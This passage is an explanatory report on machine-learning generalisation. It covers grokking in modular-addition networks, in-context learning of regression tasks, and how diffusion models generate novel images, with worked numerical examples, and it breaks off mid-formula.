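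For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, each step from one number to the next is a move around the circle by an angle w = 2πk/P, so P steps make k full turns and return to the start. The network then does the following.

1. Its first set of weights converts each input number into a position on the circle, so that a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb) and sin(wb).
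2. Its middle layers combine the two positions into the position of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Its last weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and returns the c with the highest total.

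A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when a + b − c is a multiple of P, which is exactly when c is the right answer.

Step 2 needs multiplication, which a transformer can do through attention, the part that moves information between positions in the input. Attention calculates a weight for each input and multiplies the input by it. If the weight depends on cos(wa) and the input contains cos(wb), the result includes their product.

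We can work out 3 + 6 modulo 7 by hand. At frequency 1, each step is a turn of 51.4 degrees around the circle. The angle for 3 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43, and the angle for 6 has a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of −0.78. The first identity gives (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78), or −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The table shows the scores at this frequency and at frequency 2, where each step is twice as large.

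| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the answer 2 scores highest, but the answers 1 and 3 come fairly close. Adding the second frequency widens the lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because both waves are high only at the right answer. Using several frequencies matters much more with a modulus of 113. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but it scores −0.99 at frequency 35.

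### Removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. 433 of its 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency. The network gives 113 scores for each of the 12,769 sums, about 1.4 million in total, and a formula made of five cosine waves accounted for 95 per cent of their variation. A network can contain a pattern without using it, so Nanda and colleagues also tested whether changing the neurons' activity changed the answers. That activity should affect the answer through only ten combinations, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. They tried keeping only those ten, and then removing only those ten.

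| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the ten combinations kept | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the ten combinations removed | 5.27 |
| Guessing evenly among 113 answers | 4.73 |

Removing the ten combinations made the network do worse than guessing, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and each learned its own set of three or four frequencies. Removing those frequencies again raised the loss above that of guessing, and removing all the others lowered it. These interventions show that the waves produce the answers.

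### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final frequencies, they went back through the training run and measured how much the network was relying on them. One test removed those frequencies from the network's outputs and measured the loss on training sums, which shows how well the network could do from memory alone. The other kept only those frequencies and measured how well the new method worked by itself.

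In the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised the training sums, and removing the final frequencies did no harm. From then until about epoch 9,400, loss barely changed on either training or held-out sums. But removing the frequencies did more and more harm, so the network was gradually switching from memory to rotation to answer the training sums. Accuracy on held-out sums stayed poor because the memorised material was still adding wrong scores on those sums. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed most of that material, and held-out accuracy rose sharply.

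So a sudden change in accuracy came from a gradual change inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues list an abrupt transition to a new internal organisation as a sign of emergence, but in this network the new organisation took 8,000 epochs to form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internals, explains that researchers usually derive measures of such changes from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when a network would grok.

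Networks can also learn the procedure without the delay. When Nanda and colleagues put 60 per cent or more of the sums in the training data, the networks generalised straight away and still learned to add by rotation. Grokking is useful to researchers mainly because it separates memorising from computing in time.

### Clock and pizza

Nanda and colleagues reported that, among the networks they trained with weight decay, every one that generalised used some version of this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second method in similar networks trained on addition modulo 59. They called the rotation method the clock and the second method the pizza.

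The pizza also places a and b on a circle, but it averages the two positions instead of adding their angles. The midpoint has the coordinates

cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) ).

The part in brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. Lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, and the network identifies the sum by finding which slice the midpoint is in. The midpoint can be on either side of the centre, so the network takes absolute values to remove the sign. It then uses the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t to turn half the angle into the whole angle. Simple neurons can calculate absolute values easily, so the pizza doesn't need attention to multiply anything. Its score for an answer c is roughly

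|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor makes the method fail when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the method can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. In the example of 3 + 6 with a modulus of 7, the factor reduces all the scores to 22 per cent of their clock values at frequency 1, but only to 90 per cent at frequency 2. Using several frequencies mostly makes up for this weakness.

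The weakness also let Zhong and colleagues tell the two methods apart. Removing a whole frequency would not have done so, because both methods depend on frequencies. When they reduced a network without working attention to a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza method should. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right. The accuracy of a network with normal attention did not depend on the difference, as expected of the clock method.

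Zhong and colleagues could move networks from the pizza method to the clock method by gradually increasing attention, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to use both methods. Many used neither in a recognisable form. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of one-layer networks arranged numbers in circles, as did about 10 per cent or fewer of deeper networks. Others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later work.

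The training set stayed the same throughout. The clock and pizza procedures also give the same answer to every sum, so which one a network learns depends on its design and random starting weights as well as on the data and the task.

### Why the general method replaces memory

A network that has memorised its training sums already has almost no loss, so it isn't obvious why training should replace memory with anything. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the change to weight decay. Training with weight decay minimises

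loss on the training data + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the decay. The first term falls when the network gives its right answers higher scores, which normally takes larger weights. The second term rises with larger weights. A circuit that gets high scores from small weights is efficient, and training can lower the total by strengthening it and weakening a less efficient one.

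Memorising requires larger total squared weights with every extra example, whereas a method that works for all sums requires the same total however many there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rotation needs a total of 100 and memorising needs 0.1 for each training sum. Memorising 500 sums would then take 50, less than rotation, but memorising 3,000 would take 300. The two totals are equal at 1,000 sums, which would be the critical dataset size. Grokking also requires the network to learn the rotation circuit more slowly than the memorising one, because otherwise it would generalise from the start.

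Varma and colleagues tested several predictions. They produced networks that could only memorise by giving them random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done with pictures. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, whereas networks that added by rotation did not. They also predicted "ungrokking", in which a network abandons the general method and returns to memorising. To test this, they trained a network on the whole table and then continued training it on only a small part. The general method still got every remaining example right, but when that part was small enough, the network went back to memorising and its accuracy on the removed sums fell almost to zero. The size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as they had also predicted.

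They also looked for networks that stopped partway between memorising and generalising, with both circuits equally efficient. Out of 200 runs close to the critical size, at least 6 ended with middling accuracy. Their theory allowed this outcome but did not require it, so ungrokking is better evidence for the theory. An earlier result is harder to reconcile with the theory, which holds that the strength of weight decay affects only how fast a network generalises. With a modulus of 53, Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation at their usual weight decay but did see it at five times the strength. The weaker setting may just have needed more time.

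This account partly explains why Zhang's image classifiers could memorise random labels but generalised from true ones. When the data has a pattern and there are enough examples, training favours learning the pattern over memorising the examples. But Zhang's networks generalised with almost no help from weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only reason.

### Whether weight decay is necessary

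Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their account is that it relies on weight decay, because networks sometimes grok without it. The famous run by Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay, which they had turned off to make the delay longer. In their other experiments, adding weight decay more than halved the data that networks needed to generalise.

In most experiments on modular addition, weight decay has a strong effect on grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it, and the rotation circuit did not seem to form. They did grok when weight decay was replaced with dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random neurons during training, so they needed regularisation but not specifically weight decay. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which used a modulus of 31, every run with moderate weight decay grokked, and none of the five without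 it grokked within 15,000 epochs. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks that learned addition and multiplication together took about 13,000 steps to grok addition with a weight decay of 1 and about 98,000 with 0.1, and never grokked it without weight decay.

Two theories from 2026 try to explain how weight decay could lead a network to a new method as well as remove an old one. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, point out that weight decay prevents a perfect fit. Even when all the training answers are right, it holds the scores slightly below their targets. Consider one pattern in the correct answers, such as a wave of a particular frequency. The fraction of that pattern still missing from the outputs is

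Dλ / (Λ + Dλ),

where λ is the weight decay, D is 2 for the simple network they analyse, and Λ measures how strongly small changes to the weights can currently affect the outputs along that pattern. If λ is 0.01 and Λ is 1, about 2 per cent is missing. If Λ is 0.02, half is missing. The largest errors are therefore in patterns that the network represents poorly, and these errors keep training going after memorisation is complete. The theory assumes that correcting a pattern also makes the network more sensitive to it, which strengthens the useful waves until they determine the answers.

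The theory also implies that the wait should be proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, the size of each training step. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this on thousands of small networks. The figures in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* fit this prediction reasonably well. Multiplying each weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 by its waiting time gives between 8,100 and 9,800 steps, although a decay of 1 gives 13,300.

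He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain where the frequencies come from. They prove that, in a simpler network, different frequencies compete within each neuron and the random starting weights determine which one wins. They divide grokking into memorisation and two later stages, in which weight decay first removes noise and then refines the waves at the winning frequencies.

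The timing alone does not support these theories over simpler ones. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, which has no circuits to form. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) solves a linear case exactly and gets the same 1/(ηλ) rule. The two-weight network from the start of this report shows how a linear model can generalise late. Suppose its weights begin at 5 and −3, which fit the single training example perfectly. The loss keeps their sum very close to 2, but only weight decay reduces their difference. If decay shrinks the weights by a thousandth at each step, the difference falls from 8 to 2.9 after 1,000 steps and to 0.05 after 5,000. The output for inputs of 2 and 0 falls from 10 to 4.9 and then to 2.05, while the training loss stays near zero throughout. The network generalises late without learning a new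 method, so a late rise in test accuracy does not show that a network has discovered a procedure. In modular addition, the evidence that it has done so comes from the weights and the interventions.

Other experiments have produced grokking without weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that grokked this way while their weights kept growing. Their accuracy on held-out examples later collapsed, while that of a network with a weight decay of 0.01 remained stable. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also report grokking with growing weights and no weight decay, and conclude that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights explains it. However, their networks learned from the outputs of another network that had already grokked addition with a different modulus. Without this teacher, a network with no weight decay failed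 to grok within 15,000 steps.

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) tested what happens if weight decay stops after a network has grokked a bracket-matching task. Accuracy fell by only 0.009. The paper concludes that weight decay drives compression rather than generalisation. This seems too strong, since the experiment shows that a network can keep a general method without weight decay but doesn't test whether it could have found one that way.

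Rounding error is another explanation for some failures. Prieto and colleagues found in 2025 that networks without regularisation can push their scores so high that rounding errors stop them from learning, and that these networks can grok if a more numerically stable function turns the scores into probabilities. Weight decay may help partly by preventing this problem. It is evidently not required, but it is the most dependable way to get these networks from memorising to computing. When they get there without it, something else has to favour the general method, perhaps the implicit regularisation of gradient descent.

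### How fragile the effect is

More weight decay is not always better. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argue that networks generalise well only when the overall size of their weights is in a suitable range, and that grokking happens when the weights move into that range slowly. They produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the best weight decay for a transformer was 5,000 times the best value for a simpler network with a different training method. A network's failure to grok at one setting is therefore weak evidence that it can't grok.

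In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measured how often grokking happens by repeating each experiment with different random seeds, which fix choices such as the order of the examples. The network had only 11,856 weights and was trained on 80 of the 100 possible sums in addition modulo 10. A run counted as grokked if the network got at least 70 per cent of the held-out sums right. Without weight decay, 20 per cent of runs grokked. With weight decay of 0.1, 90 per cent did, and with 1.0, none did.

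Whether a single run grokked could depend on tiny rounding differences. Ootani trained 300 networks twice, changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds the last digits. This reversed the outcome for 49 of the 300 networks, but the total that grokked hardly changed (74 in one set and 81 in the other). Graphics processors had earlier seemed to suppress grokking in single runs, but the effect disappeared when Ootani compared many seeds. The tiny network also didn't arrange its numbers in circles, so it is another example of a network that adds without using the textbook method.

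Larger networks can be more predictable. All five of Nanda and colleagues' main runs grokked. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the waiting time before grokking typically varied by 8 per cent between seeds, and by 18 per cent in a setting where chance could decide whether the network grokked at all. Researchers still choose their settings carefully. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) retuned the weight decay for most of the moduli it tested, and warns that success after retuning is not evidence that the same settings work for all of them. Grokking seems to be dependable when the settings are well inside the right range, but to depend largely on chance near the edges of that range.

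### Where the procedure came from

By the definitions at the start of this report, the correct held-out sums are new instances and the network's internal method is a new procedure. The training data are triples of arbitrary symbols, with no circles, angles, cosines or intermediate steps. Because the whole training set is known, Rogers and Luccioni's objection to claims about web-trained models does not apply.

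A sceptic can fairly reply that the circle is in the data in another sense. Repeatedly adding 1 with a modulus of 113 goes through every number and returns to the start, and the table has this structure whether or not anyone draws it as a circle. The networks learn nothing beyond such structure. Power and colleagues note that, because the symbols have no meaning of their own, multiplying non-zero numbers with a modulus of 97 is the same task for a network as adding with a modulus of 96. When Varma and colleagues destroyed the structure with random labels, the networks only memorised. So the regularity in the table determines which function a network computes if it generalises at all, while regularisation and the amount of data largely determine whether it generalises. Training adds the procedure for computing that function. The table does not determine the procedure, since trained networks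 have used both the clock and the pizza.

The result is narrow in other ways. The test uses unseen pairs of numbers, but every number in it also appears in the training data, on average about 34 times as the first number in a sum when the training data hold 30 per cent of the table. A network trained with a modulus of 113 could not handle a 114th symbol. The trigonometry it uses is centuries old, although Zhong and colleagues knew of no earlier description of the pizza method of addition. Each network also learns only one operation, from data that contain nothing else. Language models seem to use trigonometry for some additions too, but their training text is full of explanations of arithmetic, so it is much harder to show that they did not get the method from that text.

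## Regression problems solved from examples in the prompt

Unlike the networks trained on modular addition, language models can perform a task shown by examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a model continues with "dog". Its weights don't change, so anything it works out about the task exists only in its internal activity while it processes the prompt. But French vocabulary is common on the web, so we can't tell from this example whether the model learned the task from the prompt or recognised it from pretraining.

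To separate the two, researchers train small networks on regression, which means predicting one number from others. For example, each prompt might use a different line y = wx. If a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2.2) and (2, 4.4), followed by x = 3, the slope w is 2.2 and the correct answer is 6.6. In pretraining, the network processes millions of such prompts and learns to predict each y from the pairs before it. The prompts never include the slope or show how to calculate it.

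### Lines that the network never saw

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, used 20 inputs instead of one, so each task had 20 random coefficients. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on 32 million prompts, each with new coefficients, and tested it on coefficients it had not seen. On their scale, always answering zero gives an error of 1, and least squares, the standard way to fit a line, gives an error of 0 once it has 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

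Recalling the most similar training task can't explain this, because even the best match among 32 million would leave an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on only 10,000 tasks, the best match would have left an error of 0.5, but the transformer did nearly as well as before. They also restricted the examples to one region of the input space and tested the network on a point elsewhere. The error after 40 examples was only 0.004, so the network wasn't copying answers from nearby examples. It was less reliable on inputs of an unfamiliar size, and tripling the size of the inputs raised the error to 0.58.

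Another of their transformers learned to fit decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. After 100 examples in the prompt, its error was 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used general-purpose program for fitting trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when it received only the sign of each input, which was all the trees depended on. However, the transformer had already trained on millions of trees of exactly this kind.

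### Two competing predictors

A network might still blend many stored tasks instead of recalling one. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues designed an experiment that could detect this. They drew M tasks, each with eight coefficients, from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and trained a transformer on those tasks alone. Each prompt had up to 16 examples, with new inputs and new random noise.

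The best possible predictor for the M training tasks has an exact formula. It estimates the coefficients as a weighted average of the stored tasks w⁽ⁱ⁾,

ŵ = Σ pᵢw⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −Σⱼ(yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Tasks that fit the examples badly get almost no weight. This is a Bayesian predictor, which starts from an assumption about which tasks are possible (a prior) and updates it with the evidence. Its prior is that only the M training tasks exist, so later papers call it the memorising predictor.

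If any task from the bell curve is possible, the best predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This formula contains no stored tasks.

The two predictors can give very different results. Suppose the training data contain only lines with slopes of 1 and 3, σ² is 0.25, and the prompt is the one above, with a slope of 2.2. The squared errors add up to 7.2 for slope 1 and 3.2 for slope 3, so the memorising predictor gives slope 3 about 3,000 times the weight of slope 1. Ridge regression estimates the slope as (1 × 2.2 + 2 × 4.4) / (1² + 2² + 0.25), which is about 2.1.

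| | Slope | Answer for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising predictor | 3.00 | 9.0 |
| Ridge regression | 2.10 | 6.3 |
| True line | 2.20 | 6.6 |

More examples from this line would bring ridge regression closer to 2.2, but would only make the memorising predictor more certain of 3.

### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' network behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, and at 32,768 it matched ridge on new tasks. The memorising predictor also approaches ridge as the number of tasks grows, but much more slowly, and at 32,768 it was still clearly worse than the network on new tasks.

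Raventós and colleagues located the change by training the network on more prompts from the same tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra practice made the network specialise, as one would expect. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, it brought the network closer to ridge regression instead, so the threshold lies between the two. The network had plenty of practice even in the standard run with 32,768 tasks, where it saw each task in about 3,900 prompts. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which stayed the same when they trained it four times as long.

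This test is unusually precise because the lowest possible training loss and the predictor that achieves it are both known exactly. The network could have lowered its loss by specialising in the training tasks, but it ended up close to a method that does slightly worse on those tasks and much better on all the others. Minimising training loss can't explain this result, so something else in training must favour the general method.

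Raventós and colleagues blurred each stored task in the memorising predictor, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the network still did better. Regularisation is therefore a more likely cause than imprecise memorisation. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, although it also made predictions worse, and adding layers to the small network raised its threshold. But the main network crossed its threshold without weight decay, so Raventós and colleagues suspect implicit regularisation.

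The threshold also rose slowly with the size of the problem, to about 2¹⁵ tasks for 16 coefficients and 2¹⁶ for 32. The range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the network can't have needed training tasks close to every new one.

### A trade between fit and complexity

Below the threshold, a network can learn the general method and then lose it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained on intermediate numbers of tasks first approached ridge regression and later specialised to those tasks. This is the reverse of grokking, which makes sense because memorising fits the training data better than the general method does in regression, but not in modular addition.

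Carroll and colleagues explain the switch as a trade between fit and complexity that shifts during training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar idea into a formula. They treat the network's output as a mixture of the two predictors, with the log odds in favour of memorising given by

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data than the general one. ΔK is how much more complex the memorising predictor is, estimated by compressing the code and data for each predictor and rescaling the results to suit the network. Early in training, N is small, so ΔK outweighs the difference in fit and the network uses the simpler, general method. As N grows, the difference in fit counts for more, until the network switches to memorising.

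The switch happens when η reaches zero, at N = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)). If α were one half, doubling ΔK would quadruple the training needed. Adding tasks delays memorisation because it raises ΔK (the memorising predictor has more to store) and eventually lowers ΔL (a large set of tasks resembles the full range). With three fitted constants (γ, α and one in the rescaling), the formula explained 97 per cent of the variation in the regression networks' predictions. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

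On this account, the threshold might only mark the task diversity at which memorising takes longer than anyone trains. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that, with many tasks, more training only brings networks closer to the general method. In a simpler problem, predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn, their networks drifted slowly towards memorising even at high diversity. But their formula also allows the time needed to memorise to become effectively infinite. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives evidence for a real limit in another setting, where each symbol in a sequence depends on the one before. Extrapolating from its results suggests that, with more than about 5,000 training tasks, its networks would never memorise any of them.

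### Whether the general method is a new procedure

A network's answers can match those of ridge regression without the network doing the textbook calculation. Some researchers propose that transformers do something like gradient descent in a single pass through the prompt, while others argue for a faster method. Raventós and colleagues wanted more evidence that trained networks match any of these designs. The case for a new procedure is therefore weaker here than in modular addition, where interventions confirmed the method.

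Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, give a more deflationary account. They studied kernel machines, an older kind of learning program that combines fixed features of the input and never forms new ones. As the training data grew, these programs first learned the average training task. Next they learned a term that multiplies the sum Σyᵢxᵢ by the new input, which is roughly ridge regression. In the worked example, this sum is the 11 on top of the fraction, and the approximation divides it by a typical value instead of by 5.25. Finally, the programs learned higher-order terms that pulled their answers towards the stored tasks. Turnbull and Simon conclude that, if this case is typical, the general method is just an underfitted version of memorising.

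On their account, the higher-order terms depend on how far the distribution of training tasks departs from a bell curve. A large random set departs less, so the threshold in the number of tasks would mainly reflect the shape of that distribution. With four carefully chosen tasks in three dimensions, a network with fixed random features solved new tasks almost perfectly and hadn't memorised after a billion training prompts. Turnbull and Simon then trained ordinary transformers on 256 tasks. With a random set, the transformers came close to ridge regression and then memorised. When Turnbull and Simon adjusted the set to remove its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are, the transformers kept the general method for the whole run.

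This is good evidence that solving new regression tasks doesn't require a new internal method. The answers are still new, though, and transformers may learn more than this evidence suggests. Garg and colleagues found that their transformer was far more accurate than a predictor that averages the products yᵢxᵢ.

Comparing predictions can also hide differences, because two predictors can give the same average answer while assigning different probabilities to the tasks, as Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* To recover the probabilities over tasks that a network's predictions imply, Aswadi and colleagues let the network extend a prompt with its own answers to many random inputs, fitted coefficients to the result, and repeated this many times. Both the threshold and the temporary general method appeared in these estimates. But when they gave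 a network trained on eight tasks a prompt from a new task, it matched neither predictor. They could not tell whether the network differed from both or their method had failed.

### Tasks outside the training range

The new tasks so far came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left a whole region of tasks out of training. They represented each task as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions and trained networks only on tasks within a chosen angle of one pole. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on tasks inside the training region. At larger angles, they did equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. A Bayesian predictor that assumed only the training region was possible could not match this, because its best answer for a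 task outside the region would be the nearest task inside it.

The training region was large by then, since a cap extending 120 degrees from its centre covers about 94 per cent of a sphere in ten dimensions. But the threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where such a cap covers 75 per cent. The tasks near the opposite pole were also at least 55 degrees from any training task, so the networks had done more than stretch their range slightly.

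Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, derive a limit for a simplified transformer, which can solve any task in the span of its training tasks but fails outside it. The span includes every task that can be made by scaling and adding the training tasks, even in regions that training never sampled. If the third coefficient was zero in every training task, for example, the network can't solve a task where that coefficient isn't zero. Ordinary transformers are more limited. Even a small region around the pole spans all ten dimensions, yet Goddard and colleagues' networks needed a region of 120 degrees.

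In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni tested functions that differed more from the training data. They trained a transformer on a mixture of straight lines and waves. Given examples from either family, it identified the right one and fitted it well. Given examples from a line and a wave added together, a combination it had not been trained on, it made erratic predictions unless one of them dominated. Its predictions were also inaccurate for waves with frequencies far outside the usual training range.

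Networks failed even on some linear functions. One trained only on functions with two non-zero coefficients out of 20 did badly when all 20 were non-zero, and the reverse was also true. A network trained on both kinds did almost as well on each as a network trained only on that kind. So a network that appears to have learned "linear regression" may have learned a version specialised for the kind of linear function it was trained on.

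*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of behaviour as choosing a type of function from pretraining and adjusting it to fit the examples. This also accounts for an apparent exception, in which a transformer that Garg and colleagues trained to imitate small neural networks could fit straight lines too, though it needed more examples than least squares. Small neural networks can approximate straight lines, so the transformer didn't need a new type of function.

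The learned procedure can find coefficients that no training task had, but these experiments give little sign that it can find a new form of equation. Yadlowsky and colleagues' mixture contained only two families of equations, though, and Raventós and colleagues' networks needed thousands of training tasks before they could find coefficients outside that set. There might be a similar threshold for families, so that a network trained on hundreds of them could find new forms.

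## Image generators that produce new pictures

A regression prompt has one best answer, but an image generator can produce countless acceptable pictures. Almost all of them differ from every training picture in at least a few pixels, but that difference alone shows as little as a new string of words does. Most image generators are diffusion models, which train only by removing noise from their training pictures. A network that did this perfectly could only generate copies of those pictures, so it is puzzling that diffusion models can produce new ones.

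### How a diffusion model removes noise

In pretraining, a program takes a training picture x, which is a list of pixel values, and adds random noise to it:

y = x + σz,

where z is a list of random numbers from a bell curve and σ is the noise level. The network receives y and outputs a guess, D(y), at the clean picture. The loss is the squared difference between the guess and x. (Many versions predict the noise instead, which amounts to the same thing.) Training covers every noise level, from faint speckle to noise that hides the picture completely.

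To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network's first guess is a blur, because the noise could be hiding almost anything. The program moves the noisy picture part of the way towards the guess, runs the network again at a lower noise level σ′, and repeats this for dozens of steps or more. In the simplest version, each step is

y′ = D(y) + (σ′/σ)(y − D(y)).

The starting noise is then the only source of randomness, so a given network always turns the same noise into the same picture. Generators that follow a written prompt also feed a numerical version of the prompt into the network at each step.

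### Why a perfect denoiser can only copy

Squared error is lowest when the guess is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each one is. If the training data are the pictures x₁ to xₙ, the ideal guess is

D(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp( −‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ² ),

where ‖y − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between pixels. This has the same form as the memorising predictor for regression, with training pictures in place of stored tasks.

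Suppose there are two training pictures of nine pixels each, one all black (every pixel is −1) and one all white (every pixel is +1). Generation starts at a noise level σ of 3, from noise whose pixels average 0.2 and so add up to 1.8. The squared distance from this noise to the white picture is 4 × 1.8 = 7.2 less than to the black one. Dividing 7.2 by 2σ², or 18, gives 0.4, so the white picture gets e^0.4, or about 1.5, times the weight of the black one. The next two steps reduce the noise level to 1 and then to 0.5.

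| Noise level | Average pixel | Weight of the white picture | Ideal guess for every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 97% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | over 99.99% | 1.00 |

The last step, to zero noise, replaces the noisy picture with the guess, which is the white training picture. If the starting pixels had averaged −0.2, the result would have been the black one. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe this as positive feedback in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. The closer the noisy picture is to one training picture, the more weight that picture gets in the guess, and this moves the noisy picture closer still. A larger dataset gives more possible results, but all of them are training pictures.

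A diffusion model can therefore produce new pictures only if training fails to reach the minimum of its loss. Zhang's image classifiers could fit every training label and still do well on new pictures. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that a diffusion model cannot combine a perfect fit to its training data with new output. They also separate novelty from fidelity, which is how well the outputs match the real distribution of pictures. A network that generated static would have high novelty but low fidelity, so a good explanation has to show why networks miss the minimum in a way that still gives sensible pictures.

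### Two networks that draw the same face

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs. Both networks in a pair then generated pictures from the same starting noise. With 1 to 100 training pictures each, the networks copied their training pictures, so their outputs differed. With 1,000 each, they produced distorted versions of training pictures. With 100,000 each, they generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble pictures in either training set.

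Copying can't explain why the two networks agree, because they shared no training pictures and the researchers had filtered out duplicates. When trained on 100,000 pictures, the networks also removed noise from new faces as well as they did from training faces. But agreement between two networks doesn't show that both are right, because networks with the same bias would make the same mistakes.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for that bias and found that the networks in effect break a noisy picture into wavy patterns that follow its outlines, keep the strong patterns and shrink the weak ones, which are mostly noise. In the ideal version of this method, a pattern with strength c in the clean picture keeps a fraction c²/(c² + σ²) of its strength, where σ is the noise level. If σ is 1, a pattern of strength 3 keeps 90 per cent and one of strength 0.5 keeps 20 per cent. Networks trained on artificial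 pictures for which other patterns work better still partly used the wavy ones. The preference therefore comes from the networks and their training, and happens to suit photographs.

### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli went further and predicted individual pictures. They studied convolutional networks, whose design imposes two limits. The output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the picture around it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output (translation symmetry).

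They then derived the best possible denoiser that obeys both limits. It is another weighted average, but it works on patches. For pixel j, the guess is

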